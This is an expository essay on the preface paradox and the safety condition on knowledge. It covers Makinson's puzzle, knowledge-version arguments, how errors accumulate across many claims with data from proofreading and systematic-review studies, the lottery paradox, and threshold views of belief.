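# The preface paradox and the safety condition on knowledge

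## The author's puzzle and the ideas needed to discuss it

The preface paradox is a puzzle in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and rational belief. The author of a long and careful book has checked every sentence and believes each one. But she has seen mistakes in other books like hers, so she also believes that hers contains one somewhere. Each of these beliefs looks reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. The logician David Makinson set out the puzzle in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), and philosophers have since used it to test what rationality requires of a person's beliefs taken together. A later variant replaces belief with knowledge and concerns how much such an author can know.

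### The author and her preface

Makinson started from the way academic authors thank their colleagues and add that any remaining errors are their own responsibility. This is usually a social ritual that does not imply that there are any errors, but a few authors admit that there are some. Makinson's example was Raymond Wilder, who thanked his colleagues and students in a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics and then wrote of "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) recalled that he noticed the oddity in 1964, as a graduate student more interested in deduction than in probability.

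Wilder's modesty was justified, since the 1982 reprint of his book has three pages of errata, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. Other writers have made similar admissions. *Once you think you're wrong, you must be right* (Williams 2018) cites John Passmore, who wrote in the preface to *A Hundred Years of Philosophy* that he knew a priori that the book contained a large number of errors, though he did not know what they were. It also cites Hazel Barnes, who thought mistakes were certain in a work as long as her translation of Sartre's *Being and Nothingness*.

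Makinson built a general case from such prefaces. A writer makes many assertions in a book, s₁, s₂, ..., sₙ, and believes each one. Readers and reviewers have sent her corrections to her earlier books, so she has repeatedly found errors among statements she once believed. She concludes that her latest book has undetected errors too. Makinson called this "eminently rational", because the writer has learned from experience. He thought it was also rational for a philosopher to expect some of his present views to turn out wrong, while a philosopher who declared all of them correct would seem rash.

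The puzzle mainly concerns two claims. The *whole-book claim* is that every sentence in the book is true, which is the conjunction s₁ & s₂ & … & sₙ. The *preface claim* is that at least one sentence in the book is false. It is the negation of the whole-book claim, so exactly one of the two is true of any given book.

The author admits more than that she could be wrong, because she thinks that there *is* a mistake. Makinson compared his puzzle with an older one, due to A. M. MacIver, about remarks in which a speaker states a belief, say about the time of a train, and then adds "but I could be wrong". Some philosophers find it hard to see what state of mind such a remark could express. An account of words like "could" and "might" may help explain it, but would not solve the author's puzzle, because her claim contains no such word.

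### Why the beliefs cannot all be true

Here, to believe a claim is to take it to be true. *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (Lai 2025) describes a fictional historian, Anna, who believes that the Berlin Wall collapsed in 1989. If someone asked her whether it did, she would say yes. She doesn't have to be thinking about it to believe it. Most of what people believe is stored in memory without their thinking about it, and an author can believe a sentence in chapter nine while she is rereading chapter two.

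Belief of this kind is all or nothing. Epistemologists also work with *credence*, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that behaves like a probability. For example, if Anna's credence that the Wall collapsed in 1989 is 0.99, her credence that it did not is 0.01. Philosophers disagree about how credence relates to belief, including whether a high enough credence amounts to a belief. Makinson's puzzle does not depend on the answer, because his author comes to expect an error by reflecting on her record and her similarity to other authors. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she needs no rule that turns high probabilities into beliefs.

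A set of beliefs is *consistent* if all of them could be true together. Anna's belief about the Berlin Wall is consistent with her belief that Neil Armstrong and Edwin Aldrin walked on the Moon, and the two would still be consistent if both were false. Consistency is therefore a modest requirement, and anyone whose beliefs are all true meets it. The author in the preface does not meet it, which can be shown in five steps.

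1. The author believes each of s₁, …, sₙ, and these are all the sentences of her book.
2. She also believes the preface claim, that at least one of s₁, …, sₙ is false.
3. Suppose that the preface claim is true. Then some sentence in the book is false, and since she believes that sentence, she has a false belief about the book's subject.
4. Suppose that the preface claim is false. Then she has a false belief about the book itself, since she believes the preface claim.
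5. The preface claim is either true or false. In both cases at least one of her n + 1 beliefs is false, so they cannot all be true together, and they are inconsistent.

We can check this by hand with a book of two sentences. Suppose Anna's whole book consists of "World War One is also called the Great War" and "The Berlin Wall collapsed in 1989". If we ignore for now that both are true, each sentence could be true or false, which gives four possibilities.

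| Great War sentence | Berlin Wall sentence | Preface claim | True beliefs out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 2 |
| true | false | true | 2 |
| false | true | true | 2 |
| false | false | true | 1 |

In no row are all three of her beliefs true. Lai observes that an author who could hold both sentences and the grounds for them in mind at once would be absurd to add that one of them was false. A longer book makes such a preface look more reasonable, but the author's beliefs still cannot all be true.

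In a longer book, the inconsistency also requires a smaller share of the author's beliefs to be false. Suppose that a book has 3,000 sentences and exactly one is false. Its author has 2,999 true beliefs from the body of the book and a true belief in the preface claim, so 3,000 of her 3,001 beliefs are true. Williams contrasts this with *explicitly contradictory* beliefs, where someone believes both a claim and its negation. One of those two beliefs must be false, and a person who notices the contradiction knows which question to reopen, whereas an author who notices that her 3,001 beliefs are inconsistent does not.

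Williams also found a gap in Makinson's wording. An author can consistently believe s₁ to sₙ and also believe that the book contains an error, as long as the error could be in a sentence that is not on the list. Step 1 therefore includes the condition that the list is complete. Williams instead has the author think, of the statements she has made, "at least one of *these* is false". She can do that without going through them all in her head, which nobody could do for a real book.

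The author's beliefs in the five steps are inconsistent even if she never combines them into a single belief. Lai notes that presentations of the paradox usually add a principle about conjunctions, and that the charge of inconsistency does not need it. According to this principle, *closure under conjunction*, someone who knows, or rationally believes, each of several claims and competently infers their conjunction also knows, or rationally believes, the conjunction. If Anna knows that the Berlin Wall collapsed in 1989 and knows that the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, and she competently combines the two, she knows that both things happened. Michael Shaffer, whose work is among the most direct attempts to solve the preface paradox using safety, calls the step "agglomeration", and Timothy Williamson calls the principle "multi-premise closure".

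Closure under conjunction turns the author's inconsistent beliefs into an explicit contradiction. If she rationally believes each sentence and infers the whole-book claim, the principle implies that she rationally believes that claim. She also rationally believes the preface claim, which is its negation. Applying the principle to this pair implies that she rationally believes a single statement of the form "p and not p". Hardly anyone will accept that, so much of the debate about the preface is about closure. Rejecting closure blocks the route to the explicit contradiction, but the inconsistency in the five steps remains, and someone who thinks that rational beliefs must be consistent will find it just as objectionable.

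Closure covers only someone who actually infers the conjunction from her separate beliefs. It does not imply that anyone who believes many things also believes their conjunction. That would be false of real people, since a conjunction of several thousand statements is too long for anyone to think, and Williams doubts that a person can believe what she cannot think. An author may well draw the inference in summary form, by thinking of her sentences together as "everything I have written here".

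### Each belief rational, the set not

Makinson saw two obvious solutions and was satisfied with neither. The first is to accept that a person may rationally hold incompatible beliefs, which he took to be contrary to the general view of philosophers. The second is to deny that the author is rational, although the author plainly seems to be. Makinson offered a third account, which he called tentative.

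Makinson pointed out that we call not only single beliefs rational but also sets of beliefs, such as someone's whole position on a subject. When we call a set rational, we claim more than that each belief in it is rational, just as a dozen purchases may each be affordable when the dozen together is not. So the statement that it is rational for the author to believe s₁, …, sₙ and the preface claim may mean that each of these n + 1 beliefs is rational, or that the set of them is. Makinson held that the story supports only the first reading. He thought this result was surprising but not paradoxical. The paradox arises when people mistake a demonstration that each belief is rational for a demonstration that the set is.

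He then concluded that each belief the author expresses is rational but the set of them is not, a consequence he called "remarkable and perhaps unwelcome". If she wants a rational set of beliefs, she must change them.

The 1965 answer clearly diagnoses where the argument goes wrong, but it leaves the author with an instruction she cannot carry out without acting against some of her evidence. If she gives up the preface claim, she ignores her own record of corrections. She could give up some of the sentences instead, but she has no idea which ones are wrong, and dropping one at random would hardly reduce the danger of error. To be really sure that no error was left, she would have to throw out so many that, as Makinson put it decades later, she would end up "with a very slim book indeed". She could also check everything again. This is sensible for a while and improves the book, but eventually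 it takes more time than it is worth, and the preface claim is still reasonable.

By 2012 Makinson took a milder view, describing the lesson of his 1965 note as the possibility of *rational* inconsistent belief. He suggested that a person may tolerate a known inconsistency when it involves many beliefs and is hard to remove. He now considered it irrational to accept the conjunction of the beliefs, whereas the original paper had found fault with the set. An author who leaves her beliefs as they are, and whose position was defective on the 1965 view, may therefore have nothing to correct on the 2012 view.

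Makinson also found that he was not quite the first to notice the puzzle. In a two-page manuscript of 1929 titled "Knowledge", the Cambridge philosopher F. P. Ramsey remarked that we contradict ourselves if we assert p, q, r and so on and add that one of them is false, yet we can be nearly certain of each and nearly certain that one is false. Ramsey did not work out the principles at stake.

### What the author knows

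Everything so far concerns the *belief version* of the paradox, which is about what the author may rationally believe. The *knowledge version* is about what she knows. Knowledge is *factive*, meaning that only truths can be known. If Anna's book said that the Berlin Wall collapsed in 1988, she would not know that it did, no matter how many reputable sources had misled her. When people say that a friend "knew" the wrong answer, they mean that the friend felt sure of it.

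Shaffer (2018), in *Safety and the Preface Paradox*, gives the knowledge version in a form that runs as follows.

1. The author has carefully established each sentence in the book, and she knows each of them.
2. She infers the whole-book claim, and by closure under conjunction she knows it.
3. From long experience of such books, she knows that at least one sentence in hers is false. That is, she knows the preface claim.

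Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other because knowledge is factive. If she knows the whole-book claim, then it is true, and if she knows the preface claim, then the whole-book claim is false.

This conflict is harder than the one in Makinson's story. People can have inconsistent beliefs, and most presumably do, so the belief version only challenges the idea that such a person is rational. But nobody could fit the description in the knowledge version, so some line of it must be false. The puzzle is to say which one, even though each looks natural.

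Factivity also produces a contradiction without closure. If the author knows each sentence, as in line 1, then each sentence is true and the preface claim is false. If she knows the preface claim, as in line 3, then some sentence is false. So lines 1 and 3 are incompatible whether or not she ever infers the whole-book claim, and closure is needed only for line 2.

If the book contains an error, then the author does not know every sentence in it, because one of them is false, and line 1 fails. If it contains no error, the preface claim is false, and line 3 fails however good her grounds for expecting a mistake. Line 1 might then be true, since she might know every sentence she wrote. This second case is more interesting. The author has excellent reason to think that her book contains a mistake, but if she knows every sentence in it and closure under conjunction holds, she can come to know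 that it contains none by putting her sentences together. Many people find it hard to believe that anyone could know this.

The ordinary modesty of authors supports the knowledge version of the paradox less than the belief version. Hong (2023), in *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, imagines an author who writes that she believes each claim in her book but is not so arrogant as to believe that it contains no errors. This remark is graceful, but it sounds bizarre if she writes instead that she knows each claim but does not presume to know that the book is free of errors. Hong concludes that swapping the verbs in a preface is not enough to produce the knowledge version, and he builds it from a different case. The bizarre sound is also slight evidence for closure, since it suggests that a speaker who claims to know each sentence has already claimed to know that they are all true.

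### Safety

Knowledge requires more than true belief. Bertrand Russell illustrated this in *My Philosophical Development* with what he called the stock example. A clock has stopped, but I believe it is going, and I happen to look at it when it shows the right time. I then have a true belief about the time but do not know what time it is.

The problem is that my belief is true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* discusses a version in which the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago and I look at it at noon. I correctly believe that it is noon. But I could easily have looked a few minutes earlier or later. The hands would have been in the same place, so I would have wrongly believed that it was noon. If the clock had been working and I had looked at five to twelve, I would have correctly believed that it was five to twelve.

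Philosophers who defend a *safety* condition take this feature of the case to be general. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have held it falsely, and knowledge requires safe belief. To make "easily" more exact they speak of possible worlds, that is, complete ways things could have gone. A *close world* is a way things could easily have gone, similar enough to the actual situation to count. The condition is then:

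If A knows p at world w, then in no world close to w does A believe p falsely.

Shaffer relies mostly on the contrapositive of this condition, which says that if there is a world close to w in which A believes p and p is false, then A does not know p at w. My belief based on the stopped clock fails this test, because a world in which I glance at the clock at five to twelve is close to the actual one. Anna's belief about the Berlin Wall passes. She has studied the period for years, and a world in which the Wall stood until 1990 and she still believed that it collapsed in 1989 is very remote.

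Safety is only a necessary condition for knowledge, so a safe belief may still fall short of knowledge for other reasons. It does not require A to believe p in every close world. In the encyclopedia's example, someone sees a car coming down the road but could easily have been looking at a squirrel instead. In that close world she has no belief about the car, so she has no false belief about it. Because every world is close to itself, a safe belief is always true, so anyone who accepts safety must also accept factivity. Shaffer (2017), in *An Argument for the Safety Condition on Knowledge*, contends that anyone who rejects safety must also reject factivity. This is a much stronger claim, since the belief about the stopped clock is true but unsafe.

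Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard did most to develop and defend the safety condition from the late 1990s on, but they disagreed about its details. Sosa's early formulation was that if A were to believe p, p would be true. Williamson allows no false belief in any close case, and he denies that anyone can settle which cases are close without already relying on judgments about knowledge. Pritchard allows a few errors in the more distant of the nearby worlds but none in the nearest. All three give a role to the *method*, meaning how A formed or sustains the belief, and refined versions of safety count only close worlds in which A uses the same method or a similar one. So I can learn the time from a good clock even if I could easily have read it off a faulty phone instead.

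Safety is attractive partly because of how it treats inference. Robert Nozick had earlier proposed that A knows p only if A would not have believed p had p been false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one drawback of this proposal is that Nozick had to deny that people always know what they knowingly deduce from what they know. Defenders of safety seemed able to avoid this denial. But these deductions start from a single known claim, while the author of a long book reasons from thousands.

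Shaffer holds that safety nonetheless resolves the knowledge version, because the author's belief in the whole-book claim is unsafe. Whether he is right depends on which parts of the puzzle, if any, the safety condition removes: the author's knowledge of the individual sentences, her inference from them to the whole-book claim, or her knowledge that the book contains a mistake.

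## Why checking many claims almost always leaves an error

An author can be confident in each claim in her book and still expect a mistake somewhere. Suppose she checks each claim so well that it has a 0.99 probability of being true. Two such claims are both true with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, if they are *independent*, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Each further claim multiplies the result by 0.99, so n independent claims are all true with probability 0.99ⁿ. Each claim lowers this probability only slightly, but a book makes so many claims that the total reduction is large.

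### How small risks add up

| Claims in the book | Chance of no error at 0.99 per claim | Expected errors | Chance of no error at 0.999 per claim | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 69 | just under 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 3,000 | below 0.000000000001 | 30 | 0.05 | 3 |

If each claim independently has a 0.99 probability of being true, a book of 68 claims is slightly more likely than not to be free of error, but one more claim tips the odds the other way. A book of 1,000 claims has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being free of error. Its expected number of errors is ten, which is the number of claims multiplied by the 0.01 chance that each is false.

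When the error rate per claim is small, the chance that a book has no errors is about e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of errors. An author who cuts her error rate to a tenth can therefore write a book ten times as long with about the same chance of a mistake. To have a 50% chance of no errors in a book of 1,000 claims, she would have to make no more than about one error per 1,440 claims.

### What a second check does

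The obvious remedy is to have someone else check the book too. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claims in a first draft are false and that each check catches 90% of the remaining errors. The author's check leaves about ten errors, which is the 0.99 case in the table. A second reader's check leaves about one, which raises the chance of an error-free book from 0.00004 to 0.37.

This calculation assumes that the second reader is as likely to catch an error the author missed as one the author would have caught. *Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya 1976) uses the same assumption to estimate how many errors remain. Two people read the same proofs separately. One finds A misprints, the other finds B, and C misprints appear on both lists. If the readers work independently, the total is roughly AB/C, and the number that both missed is about (A − C)(B − C)/C. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar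 2025) tests the formula for the total with a combinatorial model.

In Flying Colours Maths' *The Maths Behind The Errors In The Maths Behind*, a mathematics writer estimated how many mistakes their own book contained from the ones two translators had found. The Swedish translator had found 8 and the Korean translator 15, with only 2 in common, which gives an estimate of 60. The translators had found 21 between them, leaving an estimated 39 unfound. The estimate is very rough because the overlap is so small. One more shared mistake would have lowered it to 40, and one fewer would have raised it to 120.

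Polya called independence "an essential assumption", and it usually fails in a way that makes the book look more accurate than it is. If both readers notice the glaring misprints and overlook the obscure ones, their lists overlap heavily and the formula gives too low a total. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, made a related objection to a model in which every misprint is equally easy to catch. Most readers spot "adn" and "hte" much more easily than two slips in a long German journal title, and a wrong cross-reference to an equation is harder still. Tierney proved that if errors vary in this way, a calculation that uses the average detection rate always underestimates how many survive repeated readings.

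The effect can be large. Suppose there are still 100 false claims and the average detection rate is still nine in ten, but 90 of the errors are easy, with a 0.99 chance of detection on each reading, and 10 are hard, with a 0.09 chance. The first reading still leaves about ten errors, but nearly all of them are hard, so the second reading removes fewer than two. About eight errors remain instead of one, and the chance of an error-free book is about 0.0002 instead of 0.37.

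Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, ran a randomised trial to measure how much a second check reduces errors. About a hundred postgraduate students in medicine and health sciences copied figures from 20 published clinical trials into tables. Then 86 of them worked in pairs, comparing entries and discussing each disagreement until they settled it. The share of wrong cells fell from 35.23% to 22.44%. If the students in each pair had made mistakes independently and always settled disagreements correctly, only the cells both got wrong would have stayed wrong, or about 12%. So the students in a pair tended to make the same mistakes, settled some disagreements wrongly, or both, and the trial doesn't show which.

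The proportion of trials with a wrong number fell from 52.12% to 29.54%, but the proportion in which a student had assigned the right numbers to the wrong groups of patients went from 10.15% to 12.67%, a rise within the range of chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students checked the numbers and did not think to check the groups. These were students working for a few hours, so their error rates are weak evidence about experienced authors, but a checker who looks for the same things as the first reader will miss the same kinds of mistake at any level of skill.

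Skilled people who never speak to each other also tend to make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the others all succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But several versions failed on the same test far more often than independence predicts, and on some tests eight failed together. Even if every version had failed on one test in a hundred, eight independent failures would have coincided only about once in five billion tests. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which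 parts of the problem were hardest. An author and a reviewer who learned their subject from the same textbooks are similarly prone to make the same mistakes.

### When errors cluster

The claims in a book may not be independent of one another. Suppose 1,000 claims come from 100 independent sources, ten from each. Each source has a 0.99 chance of being reliable. If it is reliable, all ten of its claims are true, and if not, all ten are false. Every claim still has a 0.99 chance of being true, and the expected number of errors is still ten. But the probability that the book has no errors is now 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, compared with about 0.00004 if all 1,000 claims were independent.

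Dependence of this kind doesn't change the average number of errors per book, but it concentrates them in fewer books. If all 1,000 claims came from one source, the book would have a 0.99 chance of being entirely true and a 0.01 chance of being entirely false. So an author whose claims are true or false together has a better chance of an error-free book than the table suggests. But few books are like that. Hong notes that the claims in a book depend on each other, but not so heavily that their conjunction is nearly as probable as the best-supported claim among them. Even in the example with 100 sources, an error is more likely than not.

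In practice, errors cluster partly because authors copy from one another. *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies*, a literature review, reports that the most cited analysis in the field found that an object's size and time in the body did not significantly predict whether removal without open surgery would fail. Four later publications cited that analysis for the opposite conclusion, and one of them also misreported the object's size as a distance inside the body. Anyone who relies on the later papers will repeat the mistake, however carefully they copy.

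### Measured error rates

The figures of 0.99 and 0.999 are only illustrations, and the rates measured in published work are worse. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers checked whether cited sources supported the claims attributed to them. The studies covered 32,074 quotations, mostly in peer-reviewed medical articles. On average, 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of these, 8.0% of all quotations, were serious errors, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. In a minor error, one article reported "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious one, an author made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited a source that never mentioned the syndrome. The error rate has not improved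 since researchers began to measure it in the 1980s.

Error rates vary widely around the average. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study of the same kind could find between 5% and 46% of quotations wrong, and between 2% and 26% seriously wrong. A bad citation doesn't always make a sentence false, since the claim may be true and the footnote misplaced. But a sentence of the form "Smith found that..." is false if Smith found no such thing, and academic books contain many such sentences. Even at a serious error rate of 2%, the bottom of the range, a book with 300 of them would have six expected errors, and if the errors were independent, the chance of having none would be about 0.002.

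Systematic reviews, which combine the results of many clinical trials, are a better test of careful checking, because two people usually extract every figure. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked 201 reviews of the harms of medical treatments against the original sources. They could not reproduce the data for 1,762 of 10,386 trial entries, or 17.0%. At least one such entry appeared in 66.8% of the 829 statistical analyses in these reviews and in 85.1% of the reviews, although 83.1% of the reviews reported using two extractors. Some of these entries may not be wrong, because in about 30% of them the outcome was so vaguely defined that Xu and colleagues could not tell where the figures had come from. Without those, the rate is still about 12%.

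These errors were clustered. Among analyses with at least one bad entry, the share of bad entries ranged from 1.9% to 100%. Analyses contained 12 or 13 trials on average. If each entry had independently had a 17% chance of being bad, only about 10% of analyses of that size would have had no errors. The actual share of analyses without errors was 33.2%, though part of the gap arises because many analyses were smaller than average and so had fewer entries that could be wrong.

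Most of the errors made little difference. Xu and colleagues could recalculate 288 of the faulty analyses with corrected data, and the effect changed direction in only 10. One wrong date in a footnote is enough to make the preface claim true, so an author can be nearly certain that her book contains an error and still have no doubts about her thesis.

### Two grounds for the preface claim

So far, the case for expecting an error has relied on calculation. The author assigns each claim a probability, decides how much the claims depend on each other, and calculates the chance that all are true. She can do this for her first book, before anyone has corrected her. The result is only as reliable as her probabilities and her assumptions about dependence. In the previous examples, different assumptions moved the answer from 0.00004 to 0.37.

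Makinson's author relies instead on the corrections to her earlier books. She doesn't need to estimate the chance of error in any single sentence or decide whether errors are independent, because she is counting whole books, and the count already reflects any clusters of errors or shared blind spots. But she has few books to count. Suppose she has written ten and all ten contained errors. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next case in a series, puts the chance that the eleventh contains one at 11/12, or about 0.92. That is good evidence, though far weaker than the 0.99996 that the arithmetic gives for 1,000 claims. She can strengthen it by counting other people's books too. Her record also omits errors that no reader has reported, so it probably understates the problem.

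An author can't learn by introspection that 99 in 100 of her checked claims are true. She has to look at how often such claims have turned out false, and if that record conflicts with her own estimate, she should usually trust the record. A pamphlet of 20 independent claims, each with a 0.99 chance of being true, has a 0.82 chance of containing no errors. But if readers have found mistakes in all of her previous pamphlets, she should conclude that her claims are less reliable than she thought.

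### "Probably", "is" and "I know"

Both grounds most directly support the conclusion that the book *probably* contains an error, which is weaker than the preface claim that it does contain one. If the book turns out to have no errors, an author who wrote "there is an error" said something false, while an author who wrote "there is probably an error" still judged her evidence correctly, even though the outcome was improbable.

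Whether an author should believe that a book contains an error, or only that it probably does, depends on the book. If it makes 1,000 independent claims, each with a 0.999 probability of being true, the probability of at least one error is 0.63. The author should then believe that there is probably an error, but it would be rash to believe outright that there is one. If each claim has a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability of an error is 0.99996, and refusing to believe that there is one seems overly cautious, given how many other things people believe on less evidence. Anyone who holds that only a probability of 1 justifies outright belief will still object. The record of errors in past books does not remove the objection, since it also leaves some chance that this book is the exception.

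"I *know* there is an error" is a stronger claim still, since knowledge takes more than true belief. Shaffer's author knows from past experience that "it is overwhelmingly likely that she has made a mistake", and Shaffer infers that she seems to know that at least one sentence is false. The knowledge version of the paradox needs that inference. If she knew only that an error was overwhelmingly likely, factivity would not rule out her also knowing the whole-book claim, strange as that would be, because unlikely things are sometimes true. The evidence in this section supports the claim about likelihood. To get from there to knowledge, Shaffer would have to show that a high probability, or a long record, can be enough.

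### The comparison with the lottery

Lotteries provide a well-known reason to doubt that high probability is enough for knowledge. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets has excellent evidence that it will lose, but most people would not say she knows it will. After the draw, a newsreader's announcement is enough for her to know that it lost, even though newsreaders sometimes misread numbers.

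In 1961, Henry Kyburg used lotteries to raise a problem about rational belief that resembles Makinson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and a rule that allows belief in anything with a probability of at least 0.99.

1. Each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, so the rule allows the belief that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 100.
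2. By closure under conjunction, it is rational to believe that all 100 will lose.
3. It is certain that one will win, so the rule also allows the belief that not all 100 will lose.
4. By closure again, it is rational to believe that all the tickets will lose and that not all of them will.

Kyburg concluded that we must give up either closure or every rule that permits belief at a probability below 1, and he gave up closure. Raising the threshold does not help, because a larger lottery creates the same problem. The encyclopedia also cites Martin Smith's point that even a threshold of 1 leads to inconsistent beliefs in a lottery with infinitely many tickets.

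In a lottery one ticket must win, so the chance that all 100 tickets lose is zero, whereas a book of 100 independent claims, each with a 0.99 chance of being true, has a 0.37 chance of containing no errors. Tickets also depend on each other in the opposite way to claims that share a source. Each losing ticket makes the others more likely to win, and once 99 have lost, the last is certain to have won. If an author rechecks 99 of her 100 sentences and finds them all true, she has no reason to suspect the last one and some reason to trust it. Her book would behave like a lottery only if she learned that exactly one sentence was false. Hong uses that case to argue that she knows less than she thinks.

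The evidence differs too. The evidence against every ticket is the same, the number of tickets, and nothing about ticket 57 in particular suggests that it will lose. In Anna's book, archives, newspapers and the memories of people who were there support the sentence about the Berlin Wall, while the sentence about the Great War has different support. Hong points out that philosophers commonly explain our ignorance about lottery tickets by saying that the evidence is perfectly symmetrical or purely statistical, and neither explanation applies to sentences like these.

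The lottery makes a poor paradox about knowledge. Most people agree that nobody knows a particular ticket will lose, so there is no such knowledge to combine into knowledge that they all will. Everybody does know, from the rules, that one ticket will win. An author's position is nearly the reverse. She has a strong claim to know that each sentence in her book is true, while her belief that at least one is false rests on probability and past experience.

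## The view that the author's inconsistent beliefs are all rational

A belief that falls short of knowledge can still be rational. Several philosophers hold that the author may rationally believe both the preface claim and every sentence in her book, and they conclude that rational beliefs need not be consistent. Makinson (1965) thought each of the author's beliefs was rational but found fault with the set. Later arguments, from probability and from the value of believing truths, defend the set as well.

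### Belief as high credence

According to the *threshold view*, a person believes a claim, or may rationally believe it, when her credence in it reaches a certain level, such as 0.9. Richard Foley called this the Lockean thesis. *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, by Dorst, notes that defenders of the view disagree about whether the level is the same for every claim. But for any fixed level below 1, a long enough book can give its author inconsistent beliefs.

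Suppose that the threshold for belief is 0.9 and that the author has a credence of 0.99 in each of the book's 1,000 independent claims. She then believes each claim. She also believes the preface claim, in which her credence is 0.99996, but not the whole-book claim. Her 1,001 beliefs are inconsistent, but her credences obey the laws of probability.

With a higher threshold, the inconsistency still arises, but it takes a longer book. Suppose the threshold is t and the author has a credence of exactly t in each of n independent claims. Her credence in the preface claim is then 1 − tⁿ. If t is below 1, this credence rises toward 1 as n grows, so it eventually reaches t. The table shows how many claims this takes. The last column is for a book in which at most one claim can be false, just as only one ticket can win a lottery with one prize. No other kind of dependence produces the inconsistency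 in a shorter book.

| Threshold | Claims needed if errors are independent | Claims needed if no two errors can occur together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 999 |

Dependence among the claims can also prevent the inconsistency. If the claims are either all true or all false, the author's credence in the preface claim is only 1 − t, no matter how long the book is.

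Requiring a probability of 1 for rational belief would also prevent the author's inconsistent beliefs from all being rational. Makinson recounts that Kyburg considered this response in 1963 and objected that it would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Anna has excellent evidence that the Berlin Wall collapsed in 1989, but she is not so certain of it that she would bet everything she owns against a penny.

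The threshold view rules out some kinds of inconsistency. If p entails q, q is at least as probable as p, so anyone whose credence in p reaches the threshold has a high enough credence in q too. And if the threshold is above 0.5, nobody with coherent credences believes both p and not-p, because the two credences add up to 1. Problems arise only when a person combines several beliefs. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) shows that a set of beliefs that meets a threshold contains all its logical consequences if and only if it is closed under conjunction.

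### Kyburg's rejection of closure

Kyburg rejected closure under conjunction because of the lottery paradox, and joked in 1970 that people who insist on it everywhere suffer from "conjunctivitis". He still accepted some logical constraints on belief. In *Rational Belief*, Kyburg (1983) defended limited deductive closure and required only limited consistency. He thought that standards of rationality should suit what people can do, while still giving them something to aim at. An instruction to believe only truths fails this test, because a person cannot use it to criticise and improve her beliefs.

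Kyburg accepted all the beliefs in the lottery paradox. None of them is itself a contradiction, and he did not think that jointly entailing a contradiction made them irrational.

Makinson argues that suspending judgement about each lottery ticket until the draw also has disadvantages, though it may seem safer. He imagines worrying about a friend who spends far too much on tickets, but keeping quiet in the faint hope that one will win before the friend goes bankrupt. Someone who believed that the tickets would lose would have a reason to speak up. The example is persuasive about what to do, but a person could also speak up because she thought a win extremely unlikely, without believing outright that each ticket would lose.

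Closure also looks doubtful to people who don't accept the threshold view. As Makinson points out, the author reasons from her past mistakes without assigning probabilities, yet it would still be rash of her to believe that everything in her book is true.

### Christensen's historian

David Christensen argued in *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004) that neither consistency nor closure is an ideal of rational belief. Talbott (2005), reviewing the book, describes Christensen's main example, which concerns three historians, X, Y and Z. X believes that every earlier book in the field, including his own, contained several errors. He also believes that Y and Z check details more carefully than he does, and that reviewers will find errors in their new books. X has just published a book too, and he believes every statement in it. If his beliefs must be consistent and closed under deduction, he must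 believe that his new book has no errors, although he is the least careful of the three.

Christensen then supposes that a Society for Historical Exactitude offers a medal and a large sum of money for any substantial work of history in which nobody finds an error within a year of publication. If X believes his book has no errors, he should believe he will win. He should then turn down a good deal on a used car, because he will soon be able to afford the car of his dreams. Christensen concludes that the requirement would send "ripples of intuitive irrationality" through the rest of X's beliefs.

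The same problem affects people who never write books. Most of us think that at least one of our memories is mistaken. Someone who denied this about herself would have to insist that other people were wrong whenever their memories conflicted with hers.

The prize shows that X should not believe the whole-book claim, since he would clearly be foolish to act on it. But it does not show that he should believe every sentence in his book. A defender of consistency could accept the story and reply that X should take a more cautious attitude than belief towards the sentences. To answer this, Christensen's side needs a reason for X to keep his beliefs.

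### Scoring beliefs for truth

Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, offers such a reason. Dr. Truthlove loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She has written a book and a preface like those of Makinson's author, so she can be sure that at least one of her beliefs is false and at least one is true. Easwaran measures how well she is doing overall by giving each true belief a positive score and each false belief a negative one, then adding them up. A claim on which she suspends judgement scores 0.

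Suppose that a true belief scores +1 and a false one −9. If the author's credence in a claim is c, the expected score of believing it is c − 9(1 − c), or 10c − 9, which is positive if c is above 0.9 and negative if c is below 0.9. The threshold for belief is therefore 0.9. In general, if a true belief gains R and a false one loses W, the threshold is W/(R + W). Dorst uses a similar argument to derive the threshold view from the aim of having accurate beliefs.

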